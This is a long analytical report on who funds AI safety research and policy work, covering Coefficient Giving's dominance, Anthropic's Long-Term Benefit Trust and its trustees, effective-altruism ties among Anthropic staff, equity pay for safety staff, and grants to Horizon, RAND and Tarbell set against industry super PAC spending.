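Including other kinds of spending lowers the share. The Alignment Project's total covers more than one year, but the table includes all of it to show its largest possible effect. Labs generally don't publish what they spend on their own safety research, so the last two rows are assumptions.

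| What the total includes | Total | Coefficient Giving's share |
|---|---|---|
| Eight private funders | $554 million | 72% |
| The same, plus The Alignment Project | $588 million | 68% |
| The same, plus $250 million of in-house lab research | $838 million | 48% |
| The same, plus $1 billion of in-house lab research | $1,588 million | 25% |

The first assumption is modest. 80,000 Hours estimates that roughly 1,000 people work on alignment and control. If labs employed a quarter of them, and each cost $1 million a year in pay and computing, the labs would spend $250 million a year. Coefficient Giving therefore probably paid for less than half of all AI safety work in 2025, even though it dominated the money available to independent groups. Its share of that independent money matters more to someone who wants to criticise the labs, since a lab is unlikely to fund such criticism.

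Coefficient Giving's share may fall in 2026. The other funders' planned and projected giving comes to roughly $790 million, mostly from Longview, the OpenAI Foundation and Macroscopic Ventures. Coefficient Giving's share would be 56 per cent if it spent $1 billion on AI, as one projection assumes, and 34 per cent if it only repeated its 2025 total. The $1 billion looks high given Berger's warning in March that AI giving might not grow dramatically, but the other funders' projections are just as uncertain.

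### Does one large funder narrow the research?

The researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt argues that a small circle of donors, including Moskovitz, Tallinn and Bankman-Fried, has put more than $1 billion into work on existential risk from AI (Fortune, 2025). The amount is plausible, because the Associated Press's total for Coefficient Giving, added to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's rounds, already comes to about $726 million, although some of Tallinn's grants were for other subjects.

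Concentrated funding can narrow a field even if the main funder has good intentions. When one funder supplies most of the money, researchers it rejects have few other places to apply, and others may avoid proposing work they expect it to dislike. Its mistakes also matter more, because no other funder is large enough to correct them. Good Ventures' refusal to fund some right-of-centre policy work shows how one donor's preferences can limit what work gets funded.

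Tallinn's fund continued to support MIRI's kind of mathematical and conceptual research in 2025, both at MIRI and through about half a dozen smaller projects. This funding came to about $3.3 million, including $1.7 million for the smaller projects, and was less than 1 per cent of what Coefficient Giving spent on AI. A second funder therefore sustained an unpopular approach, but only on a small scale. That scale could be appropriate, since most researchers may have good reasons to prefer other approaches.

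Leicht finds a similar problem in policy. In *The Flood*, he writes that the groups working on AI safety in Washington are few and "largely monopolised by a narrow strand of tactical thinking". He puts much of the blame on the groups themselves, which have reason to protect their position when new donors arrive. If he is right, more donors alone won't broaden the field, because they will find only the same few organisations to fund.

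Defenders of Coefficient Giving reply that hardly anyone else offered to fund the work. The early record supports them. Russell had no other likely donor for his Berkeley centre in 2016, and Tallinn's fund distributed only $2 million in its late-2019 round. Without Open Philanthropy, many groups would probably have had no funder.

China has 539 billionaires but no equivalent of Coefficient Giving, and independent AI safety work there has "basically no money", according to ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem*. A variety of smaller donors has not emerged in the absence of a dominant one. But Chinese law requires charities to work under the Communist Party's leadership, which discourages independent groups of any kind, so China provides little evidence of what American donors would have done without Coefficient Giving.

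The reply is a good answer to anyone who blames Coefficient Giving for being large, but a weaker one to the claim that research has become narrower, which could be true no matter how the concentration arose. It has also become less convincing as other funders have grown. Mowshowitz struggled to find worthy applications in 2021, but by 2025 he saw more good ones than Tallinn's fund could support.

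The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) shows what its recommenders would have done with more money. With another $15 million, METR would have received $1.21 million more and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund $840,000 more. Coefficient Giving could have covered the whole $15 million with less than 4 per cent of its AI grants. Some of these groups may have found the money elsewhere or preferred not to take it from Coefficient Giving. But the list suggests that projects can go without funding because funders judge them differently, as well as because money is short.

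New donors will broaden the research most if they also bring in new people to decide what gets funded. A donor who follows Coefficient Giving's recommendations adds money but not a second opinion. Some of Lightcone Commons' money comes from Moskovitz and Tallinn, who already fund the field, but a separate panel decides where it goes, so that part may add a second opinion without adding new money.

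## Trustees, staff and relatives who connect Anthropic with effective altruism

The early investors who had ties to effective altruism have little formal power over Anthropic. The company's remaining links with the movement are mostly people, including trustees who help choose its board, employees who once worked for the movement's largest funder, staff who have pledged part of their income, and Karnofsky, the husband of Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

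### How the Long-Term Benefit Trust works

Only shareholders can elect, remove or sue the directors of an ordinary company. The same is true of a public benefit corporation such as Anthropic, so people outside the company can't dismiss directors who ignore the public's interests. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that Anthropic expects AI to greatly harm or benefit people who never do business with the company. Anthropic therefore wanted someone other than investors to have power over the board.

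The documents for the 2021 funding round that Tallinn led provided for an early version of the trust. Anthropic set up the present one in 2023 as a "purpose trust", which serves a stated purpose instead of named beneficiaries. It shares Anthropic's purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. It has places for five trustees, who own no shares in the company and are paid only for their time. Anthropic's board chose the first five for one-year terms, and the trustees now choose new members in consultation with the company.

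The trust holds one special share, called Class T, which lets it elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors. In late 2023 it could elect one of five, according to TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*. Its choices since then include Jay Kreps, a software executive, and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix. The trust cannot directly dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. It would have to elect directors willing to do so, and the prospectus that Anthropic filed on 26 October 2026 makes that difficult.

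The board has seven seats. The trust elects three directors and the other shareholders elect three, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, an Associated Press report. The founders control the shareholders' three seats because their special Class F share carries 50.1 per cent of the general vote. A majority of the founders controls that share, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, so any four of the seven founders can decide who fills those three seats. The trust also nominates the seventh director, but it needs the consent of the board's nominating committee to appoint or remove that person. The trust's own three directors are one short of a majority, so it can't count on being able to replace Dario Amodei if the founders object.

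The founders will probably control the nominating committee, which can block the trust's fourth choice. Daniela Amodei, one of the founders, already sits on it. Nasdaq normally requires such a committee to be independent but exempts "controlled companies". The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's formal power over the board. This exemption allowed Amodei to join the committee.

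A large enough majority of shareholders can also alter the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, under "failsafe" provisions that Anthropic described in 2023. The required majority rises as the trust gains power. An online critique, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, objected that Anthropic had not published the details or shown that the trust could do anything its shareholders disliked. One defender argued that Anthropic's leaders might influence the trustees but did not formally control board appointments. That is only partly true now that the nominating committee has a veto.

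In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (publishing as thezvi) reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. Non-founder employees vote on such matters through Class E shares, almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. Staff with ties to effective altruism have probably pledged more than their colleagues, which would give them a disproportionate say in these votes. On his reading, they would still need the founders' support to overrule the trust.

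After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, investors and clients asked Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic. He told them it could not, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, told TheWrap that she thought it could happen. The division of seats in the prospectus supports Israel's answer, at least while the founders agree with one another.

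A trust that could easily overrule the founders might not make the company safer either. Fortune (2026) reported on a paper arguing that OpenAI's directors hurt investors and damaged their own cause when they fired Sam Altman. Altman returned, and the directors and several leading researchers who cared most about safety left.

The founders' special share will lapse once enough of them have left, and so will the employees' Class E shares. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run the company from then on. The choice of trustees may therefore become more important.

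### The trustees since 2023

| Trustee | Position on joining | Time on the trust | Link with the movement or its funders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | Founder, Alignment Research Center | 2023 to 2024 | Had advised Open Philanthropy |
| Jason Matheny | Chief executive, RAND Corporation | 2023 to no later than May 2024 | Open Philanthropy had paid to launch his Georgetown centre |
| Kanika Bahl | Chief executive, Evidence Action | 2023 to January 2026 | GiveWell has supported her charity's programmes |
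| Zach Robinson | Interim chief executive, Effective Ventures US | 2023 to January 2026 | Led the Centre for Effective Altruism while a trustee |
| Neil Buddy Shah | Chief executive, Clinton Health Access Initiative | Since 2023, now chair | Had been a managing director of GiveWell |
| Richard Fontaine | Chief executive, Center for a New American Security | Since 2025 | No known role |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | President, Carnegie Endowment for International Peace | From January 2026 | No known role |
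| Ben Bernanke | Former chair of the US Federal Reserve | Since July 2026 | No known role |
| Christopher Stubbs | Harvard physicist and former dean of science | Since October 2026 | No known role |

TheWrap counted at least two of the first five trustees, Christiano and Robinson, as connected to effective altruism. A broader definition that includes past jobs at GiveWell and grants from the movement's funders would cover all five. These links vary in strength. Robinson led one of the movement's central organisations, while Bahl ran a global health charity that GiveWell rated well.

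Matheny left Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust because of a potential conflict of interest, or the appearance of one, and Christiano left to join the US government's new AI Safety Institute. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* describes them as the trust's two AI safety experts and notes that neither had been replaced by the end of May 2024. Fontaine, who filled one of the vacancies, is a national security specialist.

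Bahl and Robinson left in January 2026, when Anthropic (2026) announced Cuéllar's appointment. Cuéllar is a former California Supreme Court justice who had helped lead the state's working group on frontier AI models. Anthropic said Bernanke would advise on its economic research, among other matters.

The newest trustee is Stubbs, whose appointment Kahn (2026) reported on 21 October in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*. UA.News' *Christopher Stubbs joins Anthropic trust*, which relays that report, says he filled one of two vacancies and lists the other trustees as Shah, Fontaine and Bernanke. In July there was only one vacancy and Cuéllar was still a trustee, so he seems to have left by October, although no announcement has confirmed it.

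Shah is the only one of the first five trustees who remains. This makes it harder to argue that effective altruists control Anthropic through the trust. But the trust has lost people who had spent years working on the dangers of advanced AI, and replaced them mostly with experts on government, economics and science. Mowshowitz thinks it looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The new trustees may be better at resisting pressure from a large company, since they have run public institutions and their reputations depend less on the small AI safety community. But they will probably need more help judging technical claims that a model is safe.

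### From Open Philanthropy to Anthropic

Karnofsky joined Anthropic in January 2025, after leading Open Philanthropy and then working on AI risk there. His conflict of interest is unusually large because his wife, Daniela Amodei, owns shares in Anthropic as a co-founder. According to Transformer, Forbes estimated in early 2026 that each founder owned roughly 1.8 per cent of the company. At Anthropic's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion, that stake would be worth about $17 billion before dilution. She has pledged to give away 80 per cent of her wealth, which would leave about $3.5 billion. Financial Express, citing the prospectus, reports that Anthropic also paid her $16.41 million in 2025, mostly in share awards and options.

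Karnofsky led work on the February 2026 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company will manage the risks of its models. Stricter rules could delay a model and reduce the value of his wife's shares, so his household's finances could have biased his judgment about how strict to make them.

Karnofsky himself raised a less obvious conflict on the forum LessWrong. The new policy recommends that labs hire independent reviewers with no financial interest in them. But he noted that many Anthropic employees are socially part of the AI safety community and could become major donors to the nonprofits that might do the reviewing. A nonprofit that owns no shares in Anthropic could therefore still depend on donations from people who do.

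In the same post, Karnofsky favoured measures that get companies to reduce risk without slowing them down. Some critics see this as motivated reasoning by someone who benefits from Anthropic's growth. But he already believed in working with leading labs when he arranged the OpenAI grant in 2017, before Anthropic existed. He can't have formed that view because of his present interest in the company, though that interest may make the view harder for him to give up.

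It is unclear whether Karnofsky kept a seat on Coefficient Giving's board after he joined Anthropic. If he did, his continuing vote on its grants would be a much stronger tie than his former job there. He would have a conflict of interest whenever the board considered supporting a group that evaluates or criticises Anthropic, and he should stay out of those decisions.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who wrote about AI risk at Open Philanthropy, later joined Anthropic to work on the character of its Claude models. He wrote that choosing safety over commercial success could cost him a lot of money, and that he didn't want this conflict of interest to lead him to increase the risk of catastrophe. He decided to accept shares for the time being and to reconsider as he learned more about the job. He also planned to keep his spending low enough that he could afford to leave, or for the shares to lose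 their value.

### How common effective altruism is among the staff

The Financial Times counted more than 60 current and former Anthropic employees who have pledged to give 10 per cent of their income. Transformer reported that nearly 30 employees had registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in early 2026. Anthropic had about 5,300 staff by the end of September, according to Mowshowitz, who cites the prospectus. The pledge count equals just over 1 per cent of that number, and the conference count about 0.6 per cent.

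Neither figure is a good estimate of how many employees are effective altruists. The count of pledges includes people who have left, and the company was probably smaller at the time of the conference. Some people sign the pledge because they want to help the poor and have no interest in the movement's views on AI. Three of the conference registrants were recruiters, who may have gone to hire people. Many other employees could accept the movement's main ideas without signing anything or attending a conference. According to Transformer, "dozens, if not hundreds" of employees have almost certainly taken the pledge, though even 300 would be less than 6 per cent of the staff.

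But the share of today's staff probably understates the movement's influence. Anthropic had around 300 employees in late 2023. If 45 of the people with pledges had joined by then, they would have made up 15 per cent of the company. Early employees also tend to own more stock than later ones and to have had more chance to shape how the company works.

Anthropic sent more than twice as many people to the conference as OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence group combined, so those four together would have sent fewer than 15. Location could explain part of the gap, since Google DeepMind is based in London, but it can't explain why OpenAI sent so few, since OpenAI is also headquartered in San Francisco. Effective altruism is therefore more common at Anthropic than at its rivals, even though most Anthropic staff have no documented tie to the movement.

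### Why Anthropic's leaders keep their distance

Daniela Amodei and Askell had both played down the connection in remarks to Wired, and some effective altruists criticised those remarks as misleading. Transformer writes that the Amodeis have distanced themselves from the movement but that their "very public entanglement" with it still matters, partly because it will influence where Anthropic's new wealth goes.

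Anthropic had commercial reasons to distance itself from effective altruism. By late 2023 the public associated the movement with Bankman-Fried's fraud and with the OpenAI directors who had dismissed Altman. TheWrap mentioned both when it described Anthropic's leaders as close to the movement. Anthropic was then trying to win business customers who were alarmed by OpenAI's crisis and wanted a stable supplier.

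Mowshowitz sees a similar caution in the prospectus, which mentions existential risk only briefly and treats most alignment problems as ordinary technical ones. He thinks Anthropic wants credit for a grand mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company. A prospectus is a legal document written for investors, so some of that tone would be there whatever the founders believed. Still, the prospectus distances the company from effective altruism's ideas as well as its name.

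Not every effective altruist objects. Robinson was running the Centre for Effective Altruism when he left the trust, and he praised Anthropic's leaders for staying committed to safety as the company grew. He said this in a company announcement of his departure, so it is weak evidence of his private views, but he had seen more of those leaders than most of their critics had. Holly Elmore, who runs the protest group PauseAI US, believes the movement's main funder, Coefficient Giving, is still too close to Anthropic. She has accused it of refusing to support her group because the funder serves Anthropic's interests. She has a stake in that judgment, since her group didn't get the money.

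The disagreement is partly about what Anthropic's leaders are denying. The company can fairly say that most of its staff and trustees have no known role in effective altruism. But the connection is more than slight, given the history of its founders, its first investors and some of the people who write its safety policies.

### Should safety staff own shares in their employer?

Frontier labs pay their staff largely in shares, including the people who test whether a model is dangerous. Suppose an evaluator has $10 million of shares and believes that a model needs another six months of testing. If the delay would reduce the company's value by 10 per cent, recommending it would cost the evaluator $1 million. An evaluator paid the same amount in cash would lose nothing immediately.

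Critics of this arrangement can accept that safety staff are honest. The evidence about a model is usually ambiguous, and it is rarely obvious that one decision will determine whether a catastrophe happens, so an honest person can easily find good reasons to prefer the profitable answer. Employees also can't settle the matter by introspection. One Anthropic employee wrote that he couldn't recall ever thinking about his shares while arguing for something that would cost the company money. A critic replied that people are often unaware of what influences them.

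The employee's better argument was that he would want Anthropic to succeed commercially even if he owned no shares. He has made a legally binding pledge to give half of his shares to charity, and he expects his colleagues to donate much more to causes he cares about. He thought his friends, his social circle in the Bay Area and his attachment to a prestigious job were much stronger sources of bias than his shares. If he is right, giving up the shares would cost charities a lot of money and do little to improve his judgment.

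Anthropic's donation matching makes that cost larger. According to the same employee, the company matches donations from relatively early staff at $3 for every $1, on up to half of their shares. An early employee who pledged half of a $10 million holding would give $5 million, and the company would add $15 million. Refusing the shares would therefore deprive charities of $20 million and the employee of the other $5 million.

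But these donations don't remove the conflict of interest. If the company matches in shares, a 10 per cent fall in their price would cost the employee $500,000 and the charities $2 million. Someone who cares deeply about those charities might feel the second loss more than the first. The argument about colleagues' donations has a similar weakness, because it implies that the whole group has a reason to want the company to grow, even though one person's refusal would make little difference.

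Carlsmith considered having a lab pay all its staff, or only its safety staff, in cash rather than shares. He also considered paying safety staff less, but then researchers who care about both safety and money might choose to work on making models more capable instead. Paying safety staff the same amount in cash would mostly avoid that problem, though people who expect the shares to rise would still prefer shares.

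Anthropic could easily afford this. It had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments in June 2026, according to Mowshowitz. Replacing $2 million of shares a year with cash for each of 500 safety staff would cost $1 billion a year, less than 1 per cent of that sum. Recommending a delay would then no longer reduce these employees' savings, though they could still lose their salaries if they annoyed their managers.

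An employee who calls for an expensive delay may be more persuasive if colleagues know that the employee owns shares and will lose money too. Outsiders can't easily tell which decisions go against a company's interests, so they have more reason to trust someone who owns no shares.

Paying cash instead of shares would do the most good if applied to the few people who decide whether a model is safe enough to release. Anthropic already bars its trustees from owning shares so that they can judge its conduct independently. Shares probably do less harm when they go to an engineer with little influence over such decisions, and the donations they fund could do considerable good.

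## Grants for policy, advocacy and journalism, and what critics say of them

The donors who fund technical safety research also fund people who advise governments on AI and people who write about it. Good Ventures' money has supported fellows in Congress, research organisations that have influenced federal policy, and a publication that reports on Anthropic. These grants have drawn more political criticism than the technical ones because laws also affect people who don't share the donors' views.

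### Horizon's fellows in Congress

The Horizon Institute for Public Service recruits people who know AI or biotechnology and places them in government offices and think tanks. Its co-founder Remco Zwetsloot described the programme in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). Fellows train part-time for about ten weeks, find a host, and work there for one or two years. Most earned $105,000 a year at the time. Horizon didn't want to pay so much that it attracted people who would never work for a government salary.

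Open Philanthropy incubated the programme and gave almost $3 million for its 2022 fellows. Good Ventures gave another $11.8 million in 2023. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which compiles tax filings, counts $30.1 million from 11 funders between 2022 and 2024, so Good Ventures supplied at least 39 per cent. Another $14 million came through two organisations that host donor-advised funds, and the filings don't identify the original donors. If Moskovitz and Tuna gave all of that too, their share would be 86 per cent.

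Politico reported on the fellows in October 2023. Lazzaro (2023) summarised its findings in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* and called the influence covert. The three senators helping Chuck Schumer with AI legislation each had a fellow, and so did Richard Blumenthal, whose fellow had come directly from OpenAI. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets nonprofits pay such fellows' salaries. Horizon has since listed its fellows on its website. Few voters would think to look there, but "covert" would be hard to defend now.

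Horizon takes no policy positions, lets host offices decide what fellows work on, and refuses money from donors who want to use the fellowship to get specific policies adopted. The last rule is useful, but a donor who wants Congress to worry more about AI doesn't need to ask for a particular bill if most applicants are already worried.

The fellows seem to vary in their views and placements. Horizon has placed nine in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Some fellows have published essays against heavy regulation or against apocalyptic arguments about AI. Horizon's other donors include the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund. NOTUS reported that the venture capitalist Joe Lonsdale supported Leading the Future, a political group that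 campaigns against strict AI rules. If the fund belongs to his family, Horizon and Leading the Future share a donor.

Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, considers it a conflict of interest for fellows to work on policies that matter to their funders. One possible example is the GAIN AI Act, which Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who had hosted a fellow, introduced to give American buyers priority for the most advanced chips. Many effective altruists want to limit chip exports to China, but so do national security hawks. Banks's office did not answer when asked whether the fellow had helped with the bill. A fellow probably has the most influence over the details of a policy the office already supports.

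Horizon claimed in its annual review to have helped more than 150 people move into technology policy by the end of 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *Horizon Institute for Public Service — Fellows Placed*. Some fellows get permanent jobs in the offices that hosted them, so the grants can affect policy long after they end.

### RAND, Georgetown and the Biden White House

RAND, a research organisation that works largely for the US government, received $16 million from Open Philanthropy in 2023, most of it in a $10.5 million gift described in Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2023). Open Philanthropy (2024) announced another $2.5 million, and Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* (2025) records a further $2.5 million, bringing the total to at least $21 million.

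Open Philanthropy let RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, decide how to spend the $10.5 million gift and both later ones. He used them for policy training, a research fund, RAND's graduate school and a centre for China studies, among other things. This arrangement limits Open Philanthropy's control over individual projects and depends heavily on trust in Matheny, whom it knew well because it had paid to launch his Georgetown centre.

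Politico reported in December 2023 that RAND had helped to write President Biden's executive order on AI, which required developers of powerful models to tell the government about their training and safety tests. RAND's spokesperson said the organisation had provided initial recommendations for some provisions, while Politico reported that its staff had supplied substantial written drafts. In a letter to Matheny published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), Senator Ted Cruz wrote that the order contained all six recommendations that a RAND official had made to Congress weeks before the order. RAND's ideas therefore probably influenced the order, whether or not its staff drafted the final text.

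Cruz overstated the financial tie when he called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies", meaning firms such as Anthropic and OpenAI. Open Philanthropy directed Moskovitz and Tuna's money and was not owned by either company. Cruz also described Matheny as a current trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, but Matheny had left by May 2024, at least four months before the letter. Matheny had been a trustee when RAND advised on the order, though, so he did have a direct tie to Anthropic then.

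The Georgetown centre received $97 million from Open Philanthropy between 2019 and 2021, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). Matheny joined the White House in March 2021 and brought in Ben Buchanan from the centre to work on AI. Buchanan helped design limits on chip exports to China, and Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep such limits. Cruz accused fellows like Buchanan of shaping policy for their organisations' funders. Buchanan replied that he had followed all ethics rules and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff.

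Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, but the government reimbursed it every month, so taxpayers bore the cost. Open Philanthropy made its first grant to the centre two years before Anthropic existed, so it can't have made that grant to protect Moskovitz's Anthropic shares. The grant may still have given Open Philanthropy's views on AI more influence in Washington, which was part of the grant's purpose.

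### The Tarbell Center and Transformer

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism pays reporters to work in established newsrooms and publishes Transformer, which covers the politics of AI. Coefficient Giving has made two direct grants to Tarbell totaling $3.7 million, and as of 2025 it supplied most of Tarbell's funding. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* also lists Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Future of Life Institute and the Robert and Virginia Shiller Foundation among the center's funders.

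Tarbell's director, Cillian Crosson, told the Washington Examiner that funders have no editorial control and that fellows and their newsrooms are fully autonomous. Tarbell claims to select fellows for "journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, not ideological alignment", according to the newspaper's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*. Transformer also promises independence from its funders in *Editorial standards and ethics*.

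These rules cover interference in stories but not donors' choice of what to support. A pitch for Tarbell on the funding site Manifund describes journalists' scepticism that transformative AI could arrive within 20 years as one of the problems with current coverage. Tarbell can therefore leave reporters free to write what they like and still hope they will take one side's concerns more seriously.

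Transformer has published criticism of its main funder, Coefficient Giving. Its article on Anthropic's donors included Holly Elmore's accusation that Coefficient Giving serves Anthropic's interests, and disclosed the funding. A publication trying to protect its funder would probably have left the accusation out, though one article can't rule out subtler influence, such as writers not proposing certain stories.

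### Campaigns for state laws

Some groups with the same funders have campaigned for state laws. Open Philanthropy gave the Center for AI Safety, a research charity, about $9 million in general support in 2022 and 2023. The charity's sister organisation, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, co-sponsored California's SB 1047 in 2024. The two are separate organisations, so the charity's grants don't show what the campaign cost.

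SB 1047 would have made developers of the most expensive models write safety plans and keep the ability to shut those models down. Anthropic declined to support the original bill and asked lawmakers to weaken the provisions for enforcing it before any harm occurred. After lawmakers accepted many of the company's changes, Dario Amodei wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

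California passed a narrower law, SB 53, in 2025, with Anthropic's support. In New York, state legislator Alex Bores sponsored the RAISE Act, which also regulates frontier developers. When he then ran for Congress, the industry's largest political fund tried to defeat him.

### The money on the other side

Leading the Future is a network of super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. It wants a single federal framework that would override stricter state laws on AI. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* tracks its filings and, in late November 2026, put its total fundraising at $80.8 million. Four people gave about 93 per cent of that. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna,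 gave $25 million between them.

The network's own figures are higher than the sums its lead committee has reported. The network claimed more than $140 million by April 2026, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026), and the Guardrails Alliance website gives $125.5 million. The lead committee reported raising $50.3 million in 2025, and a filing with the FEC (2026), the federal election regulator, shows another $25 million in the first three months of 2026. The higher totals may include pledges, or money for an affiliated nonprofit that doesn't have to disclose its donors.

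Anthropic gave $20 million in 2026 to Public First Action, a nonprofit that advocates for AI safety and is tied to three super PACs. One of them, Public First PAC, raised about $3.4 million in the second quarter, much of it from Anthropic executives and staff, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Public First Action's tie to a frontier lab is more direct than Horizon's, whose main tie is through donors who own shares in one.

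| Recipient | Sum | Period | Source of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future network | $80.8 million | August 2025 to November 2026 | Mostly Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans |
| Public First Action | $20 million | 2026 | Anthropic |
| Georgetown centre | $97 million | 2019 to 2021 | Open Philanthropy |
| RAND | At least $21 million | 2023 to 2025 | Open Philanthropy |
| Horizon | About $14.7 million | 2022 and 2023 | Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures |
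| Tarbell Center | $3.7 million | Two grants | Coefficient Giving |

The last four rows add up to about $136 million over seven years, or $19 million a year. Leading the Future raised money more than three times as fast. The comparison leaves out other grants for AI policy, such as those to GovAI, on one side and the industry's lobbying on the other. According to Lazzaro, five technology companies spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, though much of that had nothing to do with AI.

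Leading the Future's network spent $8.2 million opposing Bores, enough to pay the base salaries of 78 Horizon fellows for a year. Advertising can decide an election or frighten other candidates, while a fellow can spend a year helping to draft a bill that most voters will never read about. A fellowship could therefore have more influence per dollar, even though charities can't support candidates.

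The industry also doesn't outspend its opponents in every race. By May 2026, AI-aligned committees had spent $4.16 million supporting Bores and $2.86 million opposing him, according to Guardrails Alliance, although the groups opposing him spent much more after that.

### Does the money buy rules that protect large companies?

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gets regulators to serve its interests instead of the public's. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to pursue regulatory capture and blamed it for a wave of state bills that he said hurt startups. Cruz had made a similar argument about Open Philanthropy's grantees and claimed that the Biden order protected powerful AI companies from competition.

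The argument works because some costs of regulation don't depend on a company's size. Suppose a law requires $5 million of testing and paperwork each year. A company with $5 billion in revenue would spend 0.1 per cent of it on compliance, while one with $10 million would spend half and may have to close. A large company could therefore support the law and gain more from reduced competition than it spends on compliance. An investor in that company could sincerely fear AI and also profit from laws that result from this fear.

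But the laws that safety groups have supported mostly burden large companies. SB 53 applies its strictest requirements only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Amodei cited the exemption for smaller companies in his reply to Sacks, and pointed out that many startups are Anthropic's customers. OpenAI, Google and Meta fought SB 1047, which they would have had little reason to do if they had expected it to protect them from competition. The Brockmans' $25 million is further evidence that industry leaders don't generally expect to benefit from state regulation.

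A narrower version of the argument is harder to dismiss. Anthropic could benefit from rules that require what it already does, because its rivals would have to spend more to comply. Limits on chip exports could also help American labs compete with Chinese ones. These possible benefits don't show why Anthropic supports the policies, since a company that sincerely wanted safer AI would probably support them too.

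The donors also fund groups that disagree with Anthropic, which makes their ties to the company less worrying. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund backed a version of SB 1047 that Anthropic wouldn't support. MIRI wants governments to stop every company from building superintelligence, which would end much of what Anthropic is trying to do. Tallinn's fund supported MIRI in 2025, while he owned shares in Anthropic. Critics could answer that a donor can safely fund a demand that is unlikely to succeed. Elmore's group, which also wants a pause, got no money from Coefficient Giving. That fits her accusation, but Coefficient Giving may instead have thought that protests don't work or that her group wasn't the best one to fund.

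### Does it crowd out work on present harms?

Cruz feared that the donors' influence would lead to too much regulation, while the critics Politico cited feared it would lead to too little. They worried that a focus on long-term risks would distract Congress from rules that could restrain technology companies now.

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres set out the first criticism in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). They trace the effort to build artificial general intelligence to overlapping ideologies, including effective altruism and longtermism, and argue that these ideologies have roots in eugenics. In their view, companies use promises of safety and benefit to humanity to avoid responsibility for harming marginalised people today. They want engineers to build systems for specific purposes, which can be properly tested, instead of trying to make a safe system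 that can do everything.

The critics' argument about history can't settle whether advanced AI is dangerous, because people can hold a true belief for bad reasons. Their argument about priorities is stronger. Congress has limited time, newsrooms have few AI reporters, and a graduate who accepts a fellowship on catastrophic risk can't spend that year investigating discriminatory hiring software. Donors who fund work on only one of these subjects can change what officials and reporters think about, even if everyone they support is honest.

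There is less evidence that this has reduced attention to present harms. The Biden order that RAND advised on also had sections on workers and civil rights, and Zwetsloot said some Horizon fellows worked on auditing AI tools for equity. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the claim more directly in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three experiments, they showed 10,800 people headlines about different effects of AI. Headlines about catastrophe made readers more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained their greater concern. But the experiments tested the public's reaction to headlines, whereas a Senate office with time for only one hearing has to choose between the two subjects.

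The money also probably did not come at the expense of work on AI's present harms. If Good Ventures had stayed out of AI, it would more likely have paid for bed nets than for audits of hiring software. Critics can still reasonably object that the donors chose the wrong AI problems to fund.

### Does a closed community decide what counts as knowledge?

In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied how people in AI safety come to share beliefs. They analysed online forums and careers advice, forecasts about AI, safety research, and prize competitions. They concluded that people interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk had merged into one community, which recruits members and produces knowledge in ways that reinforce each other. Its members take the community's ideas into jobs at companies, universities and policy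 organisations.

Their criticism is that shared funding can make agreement within the field weak evidence, which is a more serious problem than friends funding one another. A student might find the field through a forum, get advice from a careers group, win a prize and join a research programme, all funded by the same few donors. Everyone the student meets might agree about the danger, but if they all learned about it from the same sources, their agreement is little better evidence than one person's opinion. Karnofsky had a similar worry in 2016, when he asked whether he was in an echo chamber.

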